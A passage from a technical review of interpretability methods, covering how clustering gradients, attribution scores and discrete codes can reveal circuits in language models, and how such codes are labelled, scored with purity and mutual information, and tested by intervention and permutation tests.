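V_in scores the gradient on every direction, Λ keeps the largest scores and sets the rest to zero, and V_out rebuilds the gradient from them. This resembles a sparse autoencoder, but for gradients instead of activations. In a toy network that stores five features in two dimensions, the learned directions almost exactly matched the five features, with a reconstruction error of 19%. Most of the tests use similar toy networks. *Gradient Atoms* (2026) decomposes a language model's training gradients in a similar way.

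Clustering can still work when each example belongs to one group. *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling* (2025) clusters gradients to find unlabelled groups in training data, and *Gradient Atoms* reports that it recovered functional groups with an F1 score of 98.7%. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) uses loss curves from training instead. Clustering tokens in addition problems by these curves recovered each digit's position but not whether the sum involved a carry. When the researchers split each curve into changes along particular directions in weight space, they also found a cluster for carrying, with a homogeneity of 0.90 (1 would be a perfectly uniform cluster).

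Another approach perturbs the weights and checks which inputs suffer together. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, sample many weight settings w near the trained ones that keep the overall loss low. For two inputs z and z′ with losses ℓ, they compute:

K(z, z′) = Cov_w[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(z′; w)]

The covariance is high if the same changes in the weights raise the loss on both inputs. In a two-layer transformer trained on modular addition and division, this measure separated the two operations, with a small third cluster for divisions of zero. But each operation had its own input vocabulary, so the text alone would have separated them too.

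In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a related measure to find 510 clusters among 780,000 tokens in the language model Pythia-14M. Their clusters depend less on token identity. For example, an opening bracket in "f(x)" and one in the list label "(a)" fall into different clusters, while various letters used as variables after a multiplication sign share one. About half of the clusters (50.8%) matched a sparse autoencoder feature in Pythia-70M. Larger models produced only 241 to 358 clusters, which Gordon and colleagues suspect is partly because the measurements become noisier. Their theory connects each cluster to a pattern in the training text that the model has learned, but a single mechanism could handle several patterns.

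### One circuit from two tasks

Rai and colleagues instead group prompts by attribution scores, using tasks whose boundaries they know. These tasks include IOI, addition, entity binding and sequence completion. In entity binding, the model might read "The medicine is in box D, the rose is in box C" and then have to name the object in box D. In sequence completion, it has to continue a repeated list of names.

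The table shows the faithfulness of three circuits found in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with EAP-IG: one for addition, one for entity binding and one for an even mixture of the two. Each circuit contains 5% of the edges.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

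Each single-task circuit is almost useless on the other task, but the mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as the circuit for that task. Only the mixed circuit's edges show the mixture, and 28% of them also appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither.

The pattern held in all ten combinations of model and task pair that Rai and colleagues tested with EAP-IG. In GPT-2 small, the sequence-completion circuit scored −0.47 on IOI, while the mixed circuit scored 0.63 on both tasks. Even when IOI prompts made up only 30% of the data, the mixed circuit reached 88% of the faithfulness of a circuit found on IOI alone.

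With EAP, the simpler gradient method, the pattern appeared in seven of nine combinations. One exception was the mixture of addition and entity binding in Llama, where the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding. The other was the mixture of entity binding and IOI, whose circuits already worked partly on each other's task. Rai and colleagues therefore treat unnoticed mixing as possible but not inevitable.

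### Comparing 136 pairs of task variants

Nobody would normally mix addition with entity binding, so Rai and colleagues also looked for different mechanisms within a task. They wrote 32 variants of the four tasks. Some IOI prompts have three people instead of two, and others replace the names with "Person X" and "Person Y". One set of entity-binding prompts lists eight items, and its variants differ only in the position queried. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants that differ in one respect, across GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

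For each pair, they found a circuit on variant i and tested it on variant j. The shortfall is:

Δ(i→j) = f(C_j, D_j) − f(C_i, D_j)

Here f is faithfulness, C_i and C_j are the circuits found on the two variants, and D_j is the set of test prompts for variant j. The circuit fails to transfer if the shortfall exceeds a noise floor. To estimate the floor for a variant, Rai and colleagues drew two random resamples of its 200 test prompts, measured how much the circuit's scores differed between them, and repeated this 2,000 times. The floor is the 95th percentile of these differences. For each pair of variants, they used the higher of the two floors. The median floor was 5.6 percentage points.

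| Task | Transfers both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly describe that task.

A one-way transfer could mean that one variant needs everything the other needs and more, but for some pairs it may only mean that one circuit is better in general. In Llama, the IOI circuit found on prompts that name the recipient first ("When Mary and John") scores 0.85 both on those prompts and on prompts with the names reversed. This still counts as a failed transfer, because the circuit found on the reversed prompts scores 0.99 on them. The noise floor also covers only the choice of test prompts, not how much a circuit would change if EAP-IG had used a different sample of prompts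 to find it.

The seven pairs that fail both ways are better evidence of different mechanisms. Three of them compare IOI with names to IOI with letters, one in each model. A fourth, in Llama, compares IOI with three people to IOI with two people and an extra sentence. The other three compare the last of the eight positions in entity binding with an earlier one. The failures vary a lot in size. In GPT-2 small, the IOI circuits for names and letters fall short by 27.0 and 12.7 points, against a floor of 4.0. In Qwen, the circuit for the eighth position falls short by only 5.9 points on questions about the fourth, against a floor of 5.3.

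Rai and colleagues also measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of edges they share by the number that appear in either. The overlap ranges from 0.30 to 0.48 for the seven pairs. It is 0.58 for two circuits found on separate halves of the same variant's prompts, and 0.026 for two random circuits of the same size. Even variants whose circuits fail on each other's prompts therefore seem to use many of the same connections.

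### Sorting the prompts before finding circuits

As a remedy, Rai and colleagues propose Data-driven Circuit Discovery (DCD), which sorts prompts into groups and then runs an ordinary circuit-finding method on each group. They tested a version called DCD-Cluster, which is not given the task or variant of any prompt.

DCD-Cluster first computes an EAP-IG score for every edge on every prompt. Each prompt gets a list of about 30,000 scores for GPT-2 small and about a million for Llama. The algorithm then gives a 1 to the smallest set of edges whose scores, ignoring signs, add up to at least 99% of the prompt's total, and a 0 to the rest. If five edges have scores of 60, −30, 9.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the first two account for 90% of the total and the first three for 99.5%, so the list becomes (1, 1, 1, 0, 0). Because signs are ignored, an edge that helps on one prompt and hurts on another counts as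 active on both.

Principal component analysis then reduces each list to 20 numbers, k-means sorts the prompts into K clusters, and EAP-IG finds a circuit for each cluster.

To choose K, Rai and colleagues used the gap statistic where they could. Clusters get tighter as K grows even if the data have no groups, so the gap statistic compares the real data with random data:

Gap(K) = average of log W_K over random datasets − log W_K for the real data

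W_K measures the spread within clusters. The random datasets, 20 in this case, have points spread evenly over the same range as the real ones. The rule picks the smallest K for which

Gap(K) ≥ Gap(K+1) − s_(K+1)

where s is a margin of error calculated from the random datasets. Suppose the gaps for K = 2, 3 and 4 are 0.30, 0.52 and 0.54, with margins of 0.03 at K = 3 and 0.04 at K = 4. K = 2 fails because 0.30 is less than 0.49, and K = 3 passes because 0.52 is more than 0.50. Rai and colleagues tried only values from 2 to 20, so the procedure could never conclude that a dataset needs a single circuit.

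### How well the clusters matched the mechanisms

For each model, Rai and colleagues built a mixture of tasks with about 1,000 prompts. Using the gap statistic, they chose seven clusters for GPT-2 small, seven for Qwen and 11 for Llama, and every cluster contained prompts from only one task. In GPT-2 small, the circuits from sequence-completion clusters were highly faithful on that task but had close to zero faithfulness on almost all IOI prompts, while circuits from IOI clusters showed the reverse.

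As a control, Rai and colleagues divided the same prompts at random into groups of the same sizes and found a circuit for each group. These circuits worked on both tasks, so splitting the data does not by itself explain the separation. The clusters could still reflect the wording of the prompts. Clustering by vocabulary alone would probably also separate addition from IOI, and they did not test it as a baseline.

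Within a task, the gap statistic chose far too many clusters, with a median of ten for datasets with two or three variants. Rai and colleagues therefore set K to the true number of variants. The algorithm still had to group the prompts, but a researcher with a new dataset would not know how many clusters to specify.

With K set this way, DCD-Cluster separated the two variants in all seven pairs whose circuits had failed to transfer. All the IOI prompts and 87–99% of the entity-binding prompts were in clusters dominated by one variant, compared with an expected 50% for random groups. Eleven of the 13 variants in these pairs had a cluster of their own, while prompts for the other two, the third and fourth positions in Qwen, were spread over several clusters.

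The results for circuits were less clear-cut. In four of the seven pairs, DCD-Cluster's circuits showed a clear two-block pattern, in which different circuits worked on different variants. A fifth pair had a weaker, one-sided pattern. DCD-Cluster therefore produced some kind of boundary in five pairs, compared with two for random groups. If both methods were equally good and the results were independent, a lead at least that large would occur about 14% of the time. On the other 129 pairs, DCD-Cluster's circuits were not consistently more structured than those from random groups.

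A clean cluster does not always indicate a separate mechanism. In Llama, DCD-Cluster put 199 of 200 prompts from one sequence-completion variant into a separate cluster, although the circuits for all the variants of that task transfer to one another. But it did not separate entity-binding prompts with commas from those with full stops at all, so it doesn't respond to every difference in the text.

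### Activations, gradients or attribution

| Grouping by | Computation per input | Numbers per input | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | one run of the model | 768 per layer and token in GPT-2 small | similar activations mean similar computation |
| Gradients | one run and one backward pass | 19 million in the smallest Pythia model | similar mechanisms would need similar weight changes |
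| Attribution (EAP-IG) | several runs and backward passes, with a corrupted prompt | about 30,000 in GPT-2 small, a million in Llama | the scores reflect how much each edge matters |
| Weight perturbation | the loss under many weight settings | one per setting | inputs that suffer together share a mechanism |

Activations take the least computation to obtain, but they include information the model doesn't use for its answer. Gradients and attribution scores are tied to the prediction but take more computation. QDG took a few hours on an A100 GPU to process 10,000 tokens in the smallest Pythia model. In a model with 8 billion parameters, a single full gradient would take up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per number, so a researcher would have to compress it first. An attribution list for Llama is thousands of times shorter. Computing those lists was still the slowest step for Rai and colleagues,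 and clustering them took very little time by comparison.

Gradients require only a text and its next token, so QDG can search ordinary text for skills nobody has thought of. EAP-IG also needs a corrupted version of each prompt, and someone has to decide what to corrupt. Rai and colleagues used a different corruption rule for each task and sometimes for variants of one task. In three-person IOI prompts, for example, they replaced two names instead of one. These rules could explain part of the difference between attribution lists. *Sparse Feature Circuits* avoids corrupted prompts by estimating the effect of setting each activation to zero, so attribution works on ordinary text.

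A list of active edges also omits what each edge transmits, so two prompts could use the same edges for different computations. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) finds a circuit for every prompt and describes it at three levels of detail. The first lists which of the 156 heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2 small the circuit contains, the second lists its edges, and the third adds the direction in activation space that each edge uses. The more detailed descriptions produced better clusters of prompts.

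More detail can also make every group look unique. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) found circuits for 64 arithmetic subtasks and compared how they ranked the model's components. No two subtasks had identical circuits, so the number of circuit families depended on how similar two rankings had to be to be grouped together. About 80% of the families appeared as the required correlation rose from 0.58 to 0.79.

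## Labelling codes and measuring how well the labels fit

A clustering or coding algorithm returns numbered groups. Researchers then have to describe what each code stands for and measure how well the description fits the inputs assigned to that code.

### Reading inputs and writing rules

The simplest way to name a code is to read the inputs that trigger it and look for something they share. People who label sparse autoencoder features often read only the inputs that activate a feature most strongly, which may not resemble the rest. A discrete code has no activation strength, so a random sample of its inputs is representative. But the sample can't include inputs that fit the label and received a different code.

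To find those, a researcher can turn the description into a rule that a program can check, such as a regular expression, which is a pattern for searching text. For a code that seems to stand for months, the pattern could list the twelve names. Two measures then describe the fit:

precision = tokens that have the code and match the rule / all tokens that have the code

recall = tokens that have the code and match the rule / all tokens that match the rule

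Suppose a code labelled "month" appears on 200 tokens, 180 of them months, in a text with 600 months. Its precision is 0.90 and its recall is 0.30. The code nearly always means a month, but most months get some other code, so "month" is too broad a label. The rule used to identify months can also be wrong, since a search for "May" will find the verb at the start of a question. Tamkin and colleagues avoided this problem in TokFSM, where the automaton that generated the data defined the states exactly.

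Precision also depends on how common the target is in the test data. Suppose a code appears on 90% of the tokens that complete the phrase "social security" and on 1% of all others. If half of the test tokens complete the phrase, precision is 0.99. In ordinary text, where perhaps one token in 10,000 completes it, precision is below 0.01.

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found a gap of this kind in Gemma 3 4B. They trained classifiers to detect 1,500 common two-word phrases from the activity of MLP neurons. The average AUC was 0.988 on test sets in which half the examples contained the phrase. But the passage in ordinary text that activated each chosen neuron most strongly contained the phrase in close to 0% of cases.

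### Comparing codes with known tasks

When researchers know which task each prompt belongs to, they can count how often each code appears on each task, as Yu, Su and Abdullah did with the subtasks of column arithmetic. Suppose 50 addition prompts and 50 subtraction prompts receive two codes:

| | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Code 1 | 45 | 5 |
| Code 2 | 5 | 45 |

Purity is the fraction of prompts whose task is the commonest one for their code:

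purity = (45 + 45) / 100 = 0.90

Purity is the average precision of the codes, weighted by how often each appears, when each code is labelled with its most common task. A purity of 0.90 means little unless the balance of tasks is known. With 90 addition prompts and 10 subtraction prompts, giving every prompt the same code would score 0.90.

Mutual information does not have this weakness. It measures how much knowing the code c reduces uncertainty about the task t:

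I(C; T) = Σ p(c, t) log₂ [ p(c, t) / (p(c) p(t)) ]

In the table, p(c, t) is 0.45 for the two large cells and 0.05 for the two small ones. Each code and each task has a probability of 0.5, so the product in the denominator is always 0.25:

I = 2 × 0.45 × log₂(0.45 / 0.25) + 2 × 0.05 × log₂(0.05 / 0.25) = 0.53 bits

The maximum is 1 bit because the two tasks are equally likely. If every prompt gets the same code, the result is 0 bits, whatever the balance of tasks.

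Now suppose the algorithm gives each of the 100 prompts a code of its own. Every code is perfectly pure, and the code identifies the task with certainty, so purity is 1.0 and mutual information is 1 bit. Yet the codes have grouped nothing, and they can't help with a new prompt. Normalised mutual information penalises this by taking the entropy of the codes, H(C), into account:

NMI = 2 I(C; T) / (H(C) + H(T))

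For the 100 codes, H(C) is log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits, so NMI is 2 / 7.64 = 0.26.

| | Two codes | 100 codes |
|---|---|---|
| Purity | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Recall of each code for its task | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Mutual information | 0.53 bits | 1 bit |
| Normalised mutual information | 0.53 | 0.26 |

Some researchers normalise differently. Dividing by H(T) alone would give the 100 codes a perfect 1.0, so a report of NMI has to include the formula. Even 0.26 overstates the fit, because the 100 codes would get the same score if someone shuffled the task labels at random. These measures therefore need a comparison with chance.

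### Labels written by a language model

A large codebook takes too long to label by hand, so researchers often have a language model read the inputs and write the description. A scorer, usually another language model, then tries to predict from the description alone where the code or feature appears. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) uses three tests designed for sparse autoencoder features. In detection, the scorer picks out the texts that activate the feature. In fuzzing, some words in each text are marked, and the scorer judges whether they are the right ones. In simulation, the scorer predicts the feature's strength on a scale from 0 to 10. Only detection and fuzzing apply directly to discrete codes, because these codes have no strength. Scores vary mostly with how the pipeline is built, so results from different studies are hard to compare.

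A high score doesn't always mean that the description is good. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) tested this by shuffling the descriptions of 50 features so that each scorer received the wrong ones. On detection, one scorer's accuracy fell from 0.803 to 0.504, about what guessing would give, so this test does depend on the description. Fuzzing was a weaker test of the descriptions, because simple rules based only on the marks beat both that scorer and Llama-3.1-70B.

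*DECODE* (2026) checks descriptions by having three language models independently describe each feature of Gemma-2-9b, which has about 9 billion parameters, and computing a consensus score for how well they agree. Disagreement suggests that a feature has no clear meaning or that the examples don't reveal it. All three models could make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence that a description is correct.

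Stored examples may also be so easy that they don't reveal a feature's misses, as with the binary "search" feature. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) instead describes an agent that writes its own test cases for features of Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters. Some cases should activate the feature, some should not, and others are borderline or deliberately misleading. The agent runs them through the model, revises the label, and by default repeats this up to three times. It can stop sooner if the label predicts at least 80% of the cases correctly and the agent's confidence reaches 85%. To measure the label's accuracy without bias, a researcher would need further test cases that were not used to revise it.

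### Codes as concepts in text classifiers

Two related projects train codebooks on the activations of language models that classify text, then test whether people or other models can interpret the codes. Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025) introduced CLVQ-VAE in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* and tested it on BERT and RoBERTa (110 to 125 million parameters), Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative and comments as toxic or non-toxic, and sorted news stories into four topics.

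CLVQ-VAE replaces each word's activation at one layer with one of 400 codes and predicts the activations of a later layer. In RoBERTa, for example, it uses layer 8 to predict layer 12. Unlike the decoder in an ordinary VQ-VAE, its decoder also receives the lower layer's continuous activations. This helps it predict the later layer, but also makes it less necessary for the codes to carry all the important information.

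Garg and colleagues measured purity by giving each word the label of the text it came from. Average purity ranged from 0.60 to 0.76 on the two tasks with two labels, where random assignment has an expected purity of 0.50, and from 0.35 to 0.47 on news topics, where the expected purity is 0.25. These baselines are accurate only for codes with many words. A code with five words, the smallest they counted, would have an average purity of 0.69 if the labels came from coin tosses. Words from the same text also share a label, which raises purity further if those words often share a code.

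Their comparison of the same word in texts with different labels is more informative. In RoBERTa, "entertainment" mostly received code 137 in negative film reviews and code 73 in positive ones. Negative reviews contained 91% of the words that got code 137, and positive reviews contained 97% of those that got code 73. The most common code for a content word changed with the text's label for 28% to 76% of content words, depending on the model and task. The codes therefore reflect context as well as the word itself.

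Four language models also judged the codes. For each text, Garg and colleagues found the word that contributed most to the classification and collected other words or sentences with the same code. The judges rated from 1 to 3 how well this material would support the classification. CLVQ-VAE averaged 1.89, a VQ-VAE trained on a single layer 1.82, a sparse autoencoder 1.80 and hierarchical clustering 1.68. CLVQ-VAE won 66.7% of the pairwise comparisons between methods, but the differences in average rating are small compared with the standard deviation of individual ratings, which was almost 0.9. The judges agreed more closely about the ranking of methods on some datasets than on others. Kendall's W, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for none, was 0.90 on toxicity, 0.48 on film reviews and 0.23 on news.

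In the human test, 14 people looked at word clouds for 19 film reviews, without seeing the reviews, and guessed whether the model had called each one positive or negative. They were right 78% of the time with clouds from CLVQ-VAE and 54% with clouds from hierarchical clustering, where chance was 50%. Roughly half of the model's positive predictions and half of its negative ones were wrong, so people couldn't succeed just by identifying the true sentiment. However, everyone judged the same 19 reviews and mostly gave the same answers, so the evidence is closer to 19 independent judgments, with about 15 correct for CLVQ-VAE and 10 for hierarchical clustering, than to 266.

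Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, presented a simpler method, VQLC, which codes and reconstructs the activations of a single layer. They wanted to match the quality of hierarchical clustering at lower cost. Hierarchical clustering compares every pair of activations, so its cost grows with the square of their number. On film reviews with Qwen2.5-3B, it took about 3.5 hours for 100,000 tokens. At 200,000 tokens it needed 229 gigabytes of memory, and it failed on larger sets. The other two methods coped easily:

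| Method | Time, 10,000 tokens | Time, 500,000 tokens | Memory, 10,000 tokens | Memory, 500,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQLC | 1 minute | 9 minutes | 1.9 GB | 2.5 GB |
| K-means | 1 minute | 7 minutes | 1.8 GB | 17.5 GB |

VQLC needs less memory than k-means because it processes the data in small batches. K-means can also work in small batches, so its high memory use here is due to the version tested.

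Three language models then acted as judges and ranked the methods by how well their concepts matched the classifier's output. VQLC had the best average rank in eight of 12 combinations of model and task, hierarchical clustering in three and k-means in one. K-means did best on news stories with Llama, where its average rank was 1.19, compared with 1.91 for hierarchical clustering and 2.08 for VQLC, although the judges agreed much less there than elsewhere.

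Word clouds showed that the codes could be narrower than the task's categories. Within sports news, one code in Qwen covered baseball players such as Jeter and another covered English football clubs such as Arsenal. Both would count as pure "sports" codes, so purity can't show whether the model distinguishes the two sports or the codebook is large enough to separate their vocabulary.

### Telling clusters apart

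A language model can also test whether two clusters differ without labelling either. Shabalin and Piotrowski used this test on MLP neurons that respond to several things. One neuron in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, for example, responds to "red", "transparent" and "visibility". For 50 neurons in that layer, they divided up to 4,096 strong activations into clusters. A judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read ten passages from each of two clusters and decided which cluster another passage belonged to. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

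The study compared k-means with several transcoders (sparse imitations of an MLP block). K-means grouped the passages by the activity of the layer's other neurons, excluding the eight most active. The transcoders grouped them by which of the features closest to the neuron was most active. In a second test, the judge read passages that activated the four neurons most closely linked to each cluster, instead of the cluster's own passages.

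| Source of the clusters | Accuracy from the cluster's passages | Accuracy from related neurons |
|---|---|---|
| K-means | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| Standard transcoder | 93.7% | 73.1% |
| Three transcoders modified to follow neurons | 91.8–92.7% | 59.8–65.7% |
| Two published Gemma Scope transcoders | 79.3–87.0% | 64.5–69.4% |

K-means and the standard transcoder did best on the second test, which surprised Shabalin and Piotrowski because neither method accounts for sparse combinations of neurons. On the first test, the 0.4-percentage-point difference between k-means and the best transcoder is within the margin of error. Justifying more elaborate methods therefore requires evidence other than how distinct their clusters look. The test is also easy to pass for superficial reasons, since a judge could tell a cluster of passages containing "red" from one containing "transparent" by spotting those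 words.

### Shared information between blocks of computation

Mutual information can also compare two sets of codes without labels. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues used it to study how far ahead a language model plans. They gave each prompt one of 256 codes, which summarised the activations at every position in all layers except the last. They used a second codebook of 64 codes for the final-layer activation from which the model predicts each new token. If the prompt's code shares information with the code for a token ten steps later, the activations already contain information related to that later step before the model generates any tokens.

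In their test with 1,024 arrays of activations, they knew the true mutual information. A variable A takes one of 1,024 equally likely values, one for each array. A second variable B equals A with probability p and otherwise takes one of the other 1,023 values at random. The true mutual information is:

I(A; B) = 10 − h(p) − (1 − p) log₂ 1023

Here h(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability p. The variables share 10 bits at p = 1 and about 4 bits at p = 0.5. In harder versions, each value stood for 16 sets of activations, either from prompts that differed by one token or from unrelated prompts. The estimates still rose with p, and they came closer to the normalised true values with larger codebooks.

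The correct ordering is weaker evidence than it seems. Raising p strengthens the same relation without changing how often each value occurs, so even a random but fixed assignment of codes would normally share more information as p rises. The improvement with codebook size is somewhat better evidence, but the normalised measure doesn't show how many bits the codes lost.

A finite sample adds another error. Even if two sets of codes are unrelated, some pairs will occur together more often than expected by chance, so the estimate is usually above zero. For codebooks of sizes K₁ and K₂ and N examples, the average excess is approximately:

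bias ≈ (K₁ − 1)(K₂ − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

With 256 and 64 codes, this bias is 0.12 bits for 100,000 examples and 0.01 bits for a million. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues give the formula with a minus sign, but the bias is upward, as the title of one of the papers they cite for it indicates. Correcting an estimate with their version would double the error instead of removing it. However, they had plenty of data, and a different estimator gave them essentially the same results.

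The main experiments used models of about 125 million parameters, trained separately on each task. One task was to continue strings from an artificial grammar. Here the shared information fell quickly, to about a fifth of its initial value ten tokens ahead, and a model with more than 300 million parameters showed the same rapid fall. (These values are fractions of the largest mutual information in the same experiment, which is a different normalisation from NMI.)

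The other task was to find a path through a graph, given a list of its connections in random order. On paths of four nodes, the prompt's code shared more information with the second intermediate node than with the first. On paths of six nodes, it still shared a comparatively large amount with the later nodes. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues conclude that the planning horizon depends on the task, and suggest that the model may work backward from the goal.

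The tasks also differ in how predictable their answers are. A grammatical string can continue in many ways, so a prompt can't contain much information about a token far ahead. The connections in a graph determine which paths are correct, so activations that only stored the connections could share information with later steps even if the model had not yet worked out a path. Running the same analysis on an untrained network would show how much of the difference comes from the data alone.

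A comparison between routes in the same graph is more convincing. Each graph had two correct paths and at least one decoy that started in the same place but never reached the goal. When the model chose one correct path, the prompt's code shared more information with the other correct path than with a decoy, 7.6 times as much on the short task and 1.45 times as much on the long one. The prompt listed the connections in all these routes, so storing that list would not by itself favour a correct path over a decoy.

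The codes leave out most of the detail. On the short task, each code summarised about 591,000 numbers, and the typical reconstruction error was 75% of the size of the activations. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues therefore treat the codes as summaries for comparison and don't interpret individual codes.

### Correlation and use

Precision, purity and mutual information compare a code with, for example, a task label or another code. None of them measures what later layers do with the activation. Suppose a plus sign appears in all addition prompts and no others, and a code appears exactly when the sign does. The code has perfect precision and recall for addition, even if the model ignores this activation and takes the operation from a different layer.

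Labels can score well even when the network has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with random weights, and many of the autoencoders' features received plausible descriptions with good scores. An untrained transformer still turns different words into different activations, so a feature can respond reliably to a word or topic that the network has never learned to use.

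In trained models, some clearly labelled features also have little to do with the computation around them. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoders with the MLP blocks they imitate by measuring how a small change in each input changes each output. In Gemma 3 4B, the two patterns had a cosine similarity of about 0.3. The features that matched a single neuron were enough to produce that similarity, while all the others together produced only about 0.05, even though they included many features for interpretable concepts, such as specific two-word phrases.

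Garg and colleagues found a smaller mismatch when they compared ways of choosing the initial codebook. Language-model judges slightly preferred the codes made by grouping activations by direction, which won 62.5% of comparisons, against 58.3% for ordinary k-means. But when the researchers removed a code's direction from the representation of a text and measured how much a separate classifier's performance fell, ordinary k-means produced the largest drop in seven of 12 cases. The researchers had trained this classifier themselves, so the drop shows that the direction carried information about the label, but not that the language model relied on it. Showing that would require changing the activation inside the model and checking whether the model's answer changes.

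## Testing codes and clusters by intervention and against chance

Researchers usually test whether a network uses what a code or cluster describes by replacing the code with another, removing it, or ablating every component except those it picks out.

### Swapping, removing and keeping

A swap makes the most specific prediction. If a code means "a carry passes through this column", giving it to a column without a carry should raise the answer digit by one, whereas a random disturbance would just make the digit wrong. In a network with a built-in codebook, the researcher can change the code itself, as Tamkin and colleagues did with the states of their automaton. An ordinary network has no code to change, so the researcher edits the activation h, for instance by moving it from the mean of cluster a to the mean of cluster b:

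h′ = h + μ_b − μ_a

The edit keeps whatever distinguishes h from the rest of its cluster. Overwriting h with μ_b would erase this information, as would decoding a new code from a VQ-VAE that has one code per activation. If the edit works, the difference between the two means affects the answer. That difference includes everything that separates the clusters on average, so if all the additions use digits and all the subtractions use words, the edit changes the format along with the operation.

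Removing a code tests whether the model needs it. When the model then fails, as the arithmetic network did without its codes, the failure is little evidence of what the code means, because a model can also fail when it receives a value that did not occur in training. Keeping only the selected components tests whether they are enough. The whole model always passes this test, so passing is more informative when fewer components are kept.

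Removal and keeping can give opposite answers about the same component. Suppose a model's answer depends on two heads, A and B:

| How the heads produce the answer | Remove A | Keep only A |
|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | right answer | right answer |
| The answer needs both | wrong answer | wrong answer |

A is sufficient but not necessary in the first row, and necessary but not sufficient in the second. The name movers in the IOI circuit come close to the first case, because the backup heads take over when the name movers are removed. Their relation to the S-inhibition heads is more like the second case, because name movers copy whichever name they attend to, and without the S-inhibition heads nothing steers them away from "John".

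The backup heads are easy to miss with either test because they do little while the name movers work. To find them, a researcher has to disable the name movers and then look for heads whose contribution grows.

### How often chance does as well

A permutation test measures how easily a good score could arise by luck. Suppose 50 addition and 50 subtraction prompts receive two codes. Code 1 covers 33 additions and 17 subtractions, and code 2 covers the rest, so purity is 0.66. The researcher shuffles the task labels 1,000 times, leaves the codes alone and recalculates purity each time. A typical shuffle gives about 0.54. If three shuffles reach 0.66 or more, then:

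p = (3 + 1) / (1,000 + 1) = 4/1,001 ≈ 0.004

The added 1 counts the real labelling as one of the possible arrangements. Without it, a test in which no shuffle matched the real score would give p = 0, which no finite number of shuffles can justify. The smallest possible p-value is 1/1,001 with 1,000 shuffles and 1/6 with five.

A small p doesn't mean the codes are accurate, and these put a third of the prompts with the wrong task. It also doesn't rule out wording as the explanation, since codes that merely track the plus sign would pass easily. The shuffle also has to reflect how the data were produced. If many words come from the same film review and share its label, the researcher should shuffle labels between reviews, because shuffling them word by word understates how well codes can match the labels by chance. Anyone who tests 500 meaningless codes should expect about two to reach p =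 0.004.

Other controls rule out other explanations:

| Control | What it holds constant | What follows if the control does as well |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | the codes and how often each occurs | the codes carry no detectable information about the labels |
| Random groups of equal size | the number of prompts or components | any group of that size would do |
| Null clusters | the whole procedure, including the selection of the best clusters | the procedure creates the structure |
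| Untrained network | the architecture and the input text | the structure doesn't depend on what the network learned |

Rai and colleagues used random groups when they tested their clusters of prompts. The same idea works for groups of attention heads.

### Heads that switch together

In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) asked whether heads that are active together form a circuit. Xu tested two ordinary ("dense") models, OLMo 1B and Pythia 1B, and one mixture-of-experts model, OLMoE-1B-7B. Each layer of a mixture-of-experts model has many alternative MLP blocks, 64 in OLMoE, and sends each token to a few of them. As a result, OLMoE uses only about 1 billion of its roughly 7 billion parameters for any one token.

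For each of 2,000 prompts, Xu recorded the largest attention weight that each head gave to any single token. A head counted as on (s = +1) if this weight was above the head's own median and off (s = −1) otherwise, so every head was on for half the prompts. Xu then fitted an Ising model, which physicists devised for magnets:

P(s) ∝ exp(Σ_i b_i s_i + Σ_i<j J_ij s_i s_j)

J_ij measures how strongly heads i and j switch together after allowing for all the others. If heads 1 and 3 both follow head 2, they are correlated, but J₁₃ can still be close to zero. Xu then grouped the heads by spectral clustering on the absolute values of J. Xu used labels for known types of head, such as previous-token heads, to choose the number of clusters and help pick the group to test, so the search was not fully unsupervised.

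The "closure" test sets the outputs of the group's heads to zero and compares the damage with that from zeroing five random sets of the same size. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right token, so damage should raise it. The z-scores measure how far the group's result is from the random average, in standard deviations of the random results.

| Model and text | Heads | Change in loss, group | Change in loss, random sets | z, loss | z, accuracy |
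|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, artificial | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 ± 0.69 | +1.8 | −2.0 |
| Pythia, artificial | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 ± 0.60 | +2.1 | −1.2 |
| OLMo, natural | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 ± 0.04 | +36.4 | −50.6 |
| Pythia, natural | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 ± 0.15 | +2.0 | −9.9 |
| OLMoE, natural (637 prompts) | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 ± 0.11 | −5.6 | −0.2 |

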